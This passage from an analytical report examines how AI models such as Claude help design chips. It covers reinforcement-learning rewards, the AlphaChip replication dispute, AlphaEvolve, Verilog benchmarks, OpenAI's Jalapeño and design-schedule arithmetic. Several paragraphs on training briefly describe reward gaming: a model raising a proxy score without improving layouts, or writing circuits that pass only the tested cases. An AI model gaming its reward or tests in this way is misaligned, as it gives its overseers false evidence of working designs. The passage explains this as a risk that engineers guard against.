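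Such a comparison can easily mislead. Suppose Claude helps an engineer write the code for a circuit in two weeks, and the team believes Nvidia would need eight, an apparent fourfold speedup. If Nvidia really needs four weeks, the speedup is only twofold, and if those four weeks include verification that Anthropic has yet to do, there may be no speedup. Anthropic also hasn't announced a tape-out, so it can't yet know how many mistakes the faster work left in the design.

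Anthropic has approached several makers of chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), for proprietary design data to improve Claude, according to the same Chinese account. This suggests that Anthropic thinks Claude still has a lot to learn about chips. Chip companies keep their best designs secret, so a model can't learn from them as it does from public software.

The EDA companies have a reason to refuse, because they sell their own AI tools. In February 2026 Cadence introduced an AI agent that helps engineers design, debug and verify chips, according to Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026).

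### Teaching Claude to design chips

Anthropic was recruiting people to train Claude in chip design three weeks before it confirmed its chip team. The job listing, *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (13 July 2026), is for the group that trains Claude to write code, not the silicon team. The pay is $500,000 to $850,000 a year, so even the minimum is above the maximum for Anthropic's silicon engineers. Anthropic is looking for people who have taped out chips. It calls hardware design "exactly the sort of domain we want Claude to excel at", and may want the skill for its customers as well as for its own chip.

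The engineer would build tasks for training Claude with reinforcement learning, and programs to score its attempts. The tasks would cover writing RTL, verifying designs (including by formal proof) and improving physical layouts.

Anthropic also wants the engineer to deal with the slowness of EDA tools and to devise "proxy rewards", quick substitutes for the real score. The arithmetic shows why it needs them. Suppose the training run requires 100,000 attempts at laying out a circuit, and the design software takes six hours to finish and check each layout:

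100,000 × 6 hours = 600,000 hours

Even with 1,000 copies of the software running at once, scoring all the attempts takes 25 days, and the accelerators training the model may have to wait for the scores. A program that estimates a layout's quality in ten seconds could score them all in about 17 minutes on the same 1,000 machines.

The model may learn to raise the estimator's score without improving the layout. If the estimator rewards short wires, for example, the model may pack circuits so tightly that there is no room for all the wires between them. Engineers can guard against this by running the slow software on a sample of the layouts. Checking 1% of them in the example would take six hours.

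Verification needs a different kind of reward. If Claude were rewarded for every test a circuit passed, it could learn to write circuits that handle only the tested cases. Rewarding formal proofs is stricter because a proof covers every possible input. People still have to decide what to prove, since a proof that a circuit never sends two messages at once doesn't establish that it sends the right message.

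### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google ran into slow scoring years earlier with AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system for one step of physical design. Its creators began the project in 2018, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with them about their new chip-design company.

AlphaChip arranges macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. The number of possible arrangements is enormous. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 items in 1,000 positions. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature:

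1. A neural network examines the connections between the circuits and chooses a position on a grid for the largest macro.
2. It places the remaining macros one at a time, from larger to smaller.
3. A conventional program arranges the millions of small logic cells around them, in clusters.
4. A formula estimates the total wire length, the crowding of the wires and the density of the cells, and the training process uses that score to adjust the network.

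The formula can estimate the length of a wire as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the points the wire connects. If a wire connects points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. This takes almost no time to calculate. But the real wire may have to go around other wires, and the estimate can't show whether a signal will arrive on time.

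Google's researchers first trained the network on other TPU blocks so that it could apply what it learned to new ones. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could take months. Google used the method in its next TPU.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce Google's results, using its released code and rebuilding the parts it had kept private. On public chip designs, Google's method generally did no better than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a dead end. A commercial tool from Cadence usually did better. They also found only a weak connection between the quick score and the quality of the finished layout.

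Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as published. The paper says they skipped the training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too soon. It also says the critics' test designs used older manufacturing processes than modern TPUs do.

The objection about earlier training is serious because learning from experience was the method's main advantage. But Google had not released a trained network when the critics did their work, and outsiders still can't repeat the experiment on Google's private TPU designs. The failed replication shows that an outside team could not get the advertised benefit from the public code, but Google may still benefit from the method.

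Google has kept using AlphaChip. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), Goldie and Mirhoseini report that it placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. Wires in its layouts were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in layouts by Google's engineers. Shorter wires are a useful improvement, but they don't show that Google finished any TPU sooner. The time between its main training chips did not shrink noticeably after it adopted AlphaChip, but the later chips were more complex, which may have offset any time AlphaChip saved.

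### From one circuit to a whole processor

In 2025 Google DeepMind applied a language model to a smaller part of a TPU. Its system AlphaEvolve asks a model for changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised. As an illustration, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers needs only 9 bits for the result, because the largest possible sum is 255 + 255 = 510. If it used 12 bits, 3 would be unnecessary.

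Google's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues report that the software that turns RTL into physical circuits independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve found it earlier in the process, but the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

Writing new circuits and tests is harder than trimming an existing circuit. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a 2025 benchmark by Pinckney, Deng, Ho and colleagues at Nvidia, contains 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. Verilog is a language for writing RTL, and the problems cover 13 kinds of task, including writing circuits, fixing them and creating tests. The best model got no more than 34% of the code-writing problems right on its first attempt. Models had scored around 60% on an older benchmark of small, self-contained circuits. Agents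 had particular trouble with verification and with reusing existing code, which both take up much of the time in a real project.

The 34% score is from mid-2025, and current models would probably do much better because they have improved so much at ordinary programming. But whatever its score, a model that writes both a circuit and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the specification requires a counter to stop at 255, but the model writes a circuit that returns to zero and a test that checks for a return to zero. The circuit passes, and a person or a separately developed reference model has to catch the mistake.

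By 2026, AI agents were attempting to design whole processors. The start-up Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification, and within 12 hours the agent produced a processor design complete enough to send to a foundry, according to Tom's Hardware. The processor used RISC-V, an open instruction set with many public examples. The computing power the agent needs grows faster than the complexity of the design, according to the article, so it would be less practical for a commercial chip. An AI accelerator also has HBM connections, chip-to-chip links, a very large package and a far longer specification.

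Verkor had not manufactured its processor. Others had already manufactured an AI-designed chip, although Tom's Hardware writes that none had reached silicon. Shuyao Cheng and colleagues in China reported in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) that they had taped out a RISC-V processor that their software designed in five hours. The manufactured chip ran Linux and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. Their software worked out the logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without using a language model. In the same year, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues described in *Chip-Chat* how they had designed a simple 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4 and sent it to be made.

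Both processors are tiny compared with an AI accelerator, so they are poor evidence of how long a large chip would take to design. They do show that a foundry can make an AI-written design and, in the Chinese case, that the resulting chip works.

### What AI did for Jalapeño

Jalapeño is better evidence, because it is a large, modern accelerator and contains circuits that AI models helped to optimise. In its joint announcement with Broadcom in June 2026, OpenAI credited its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process". It also credited close work between hardware and software engineers, and Broadcom's experience. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, didn't mention AI design tools in his statement in the announcement.

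In August OpenAI said that AI had helped the team try different implementations and had shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. AI also improved the chip's arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power on it without missing the deadline. Some of the benefit therefore went into making the chip faster rather than finishing it sooner.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given the most concrete account. Engineers gave the models components that people had already optimised, and the models used a lot of computing power to search for better versions. This made the components significantly smaller and saved weeks, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider interview. On OpenAI's podcast in October 2025, Brockman said human designers could have found the same improvements, which were often already on their lists,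 but might have needed another month to reach them.

Other sources make stronger claims about the time saved. Brockman told CNBC that the extent to which AI had shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. SiliconANGLE attributes the nine-month design time to AI automation. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved typical development timelines.

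These accounts are compatible if they measure different things. If AI saved eight weeks, the nine-month design would otherwise have taken about 11 months, so AI cut the time by less than a fifth. AI would have had to save nine months to halve the design time on its own. Most of the time OpenAI saved compared with a typical project could have come from Broadcom's ready-made blocks, an experienced team and a chip that only had to do inference. OpenAI has no version of Jalapeño designed without AI for comparison.

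In November OpenAI published more results, including improved circuits in the manufactured Jalapeño and better versions of existing RISC-V processors. It also tested whether its models could design a RISC-V processor from a specification. OpenAI is now applying its methods to AMD's hardware. This matters because AMD, an established chip company, can compare the results with its own engineers' work.

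### Faster software after the chip arrives

The clearest time savings so far are in programming chips that already exist. OpenAI used Codex with its GPT-Astra model to get three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, although it had not planned for those models when it designed the chip. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. If those parts took half the model's running time and became 1.65 times as fast, the whole model would run about 1.25 times as fast.

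OpenAI also made Jalapeño easier for AI to program. The programmer, human or AI, decides where data goes and when the chip moves it, and the chip's timing is predictable. An AI model can therefore try a change, measure the difference and learn what caused it. Anthropic could design its own chip the same way if Claude will write most of the kernels.

Anthropic reports an even larger time saving on AMD's MI355X GPU. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to do software work that could previously take up to 12 months, and it wrote nearly all the kernels without human help. The three days covered prompt processing for one model, not decode. The MI355X was also a finished product with documentation and working software from AMD. On the first samples of a new chip, a wrong answer might come from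 the kernel, the compiler or the hardware, and Claude would have to find out which.

Even so, AI-written kernels could make a small chip programme more affordable. If using Claude halved the number of programmers in the earlier break-even calculation, design and software would cost $700 million instead of $900 million. At the same saving per chip, Anthropic would break even at about 111,000 chips instead of 143,000.

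### How much time AI could save

Suppose a chip takes 30 months from the start of architecture work to deployment, and design and verification take 18 of them. The other 12 months are for manufacture, packaging and bring-up. If AI halves the time for design and verification, the total is:

18 ÷ 2 + 12 = 21 months

AI has doubled the speed of the design work, but the chip arrives only 30% sooner. The table shows how the total time changes with larger gains in design speed.

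| Speed of design and verification | Time for design and verification | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 18 months | 30 months | None |
| 1.25 times as fast | 14.4 months | 26.4 months | 12% |
| 2 times as fast | 9 months | 21 months | 30% |
| 4 times as fast | 4.5 months | 16.5 months | 45% |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 months | 13.8 months | 54% |
| Instant | 0 | 12 months | 60% |

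Even if an AI could design a perfect chip instantly, a year of waiting and testing would remain. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* makes a similar point about OpenAI's chip, which still needed testing, higher yields, working servers and mature software after tape-out. AI can shorten some of that work, particularly the software, but it can't make the foundry print a chip's layers much faster. If it also took two months off bring-up, the 21 months would become 19.

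Halving the whole 18 months is also difficult because engineers do many of the tasks at the same time. If writing the RTL holds up everyone else for only four of the 18 months, doing it ten times as fast saves 3.6 months. Verification then determines how long the project takes. Simulations and layout software still take hours or days to run, whether a person or Claude uses them.

Companies may also use the gain from AI tools to build more complicated chips. SemiAnalysis writes that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%. At those rates, the effort needed for a new chip rises by about 25% a year (1.5 ÷ 1.2) and doubles in a little over three years. A tool that halved the effort once would offset only about three years of that growth.

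Anthropic's typical schedule in the previous section was 40 months, including 13 for design and verification. Halving those 13 months would move the first deployment from November 2029 to about April 2029. The schedule includes time for a small correction to the first version, but a failed first version would add another 11 months. Claude would therefore save Anthropic more time by catching the fault behind such a failure than by halving the time for design and verification.
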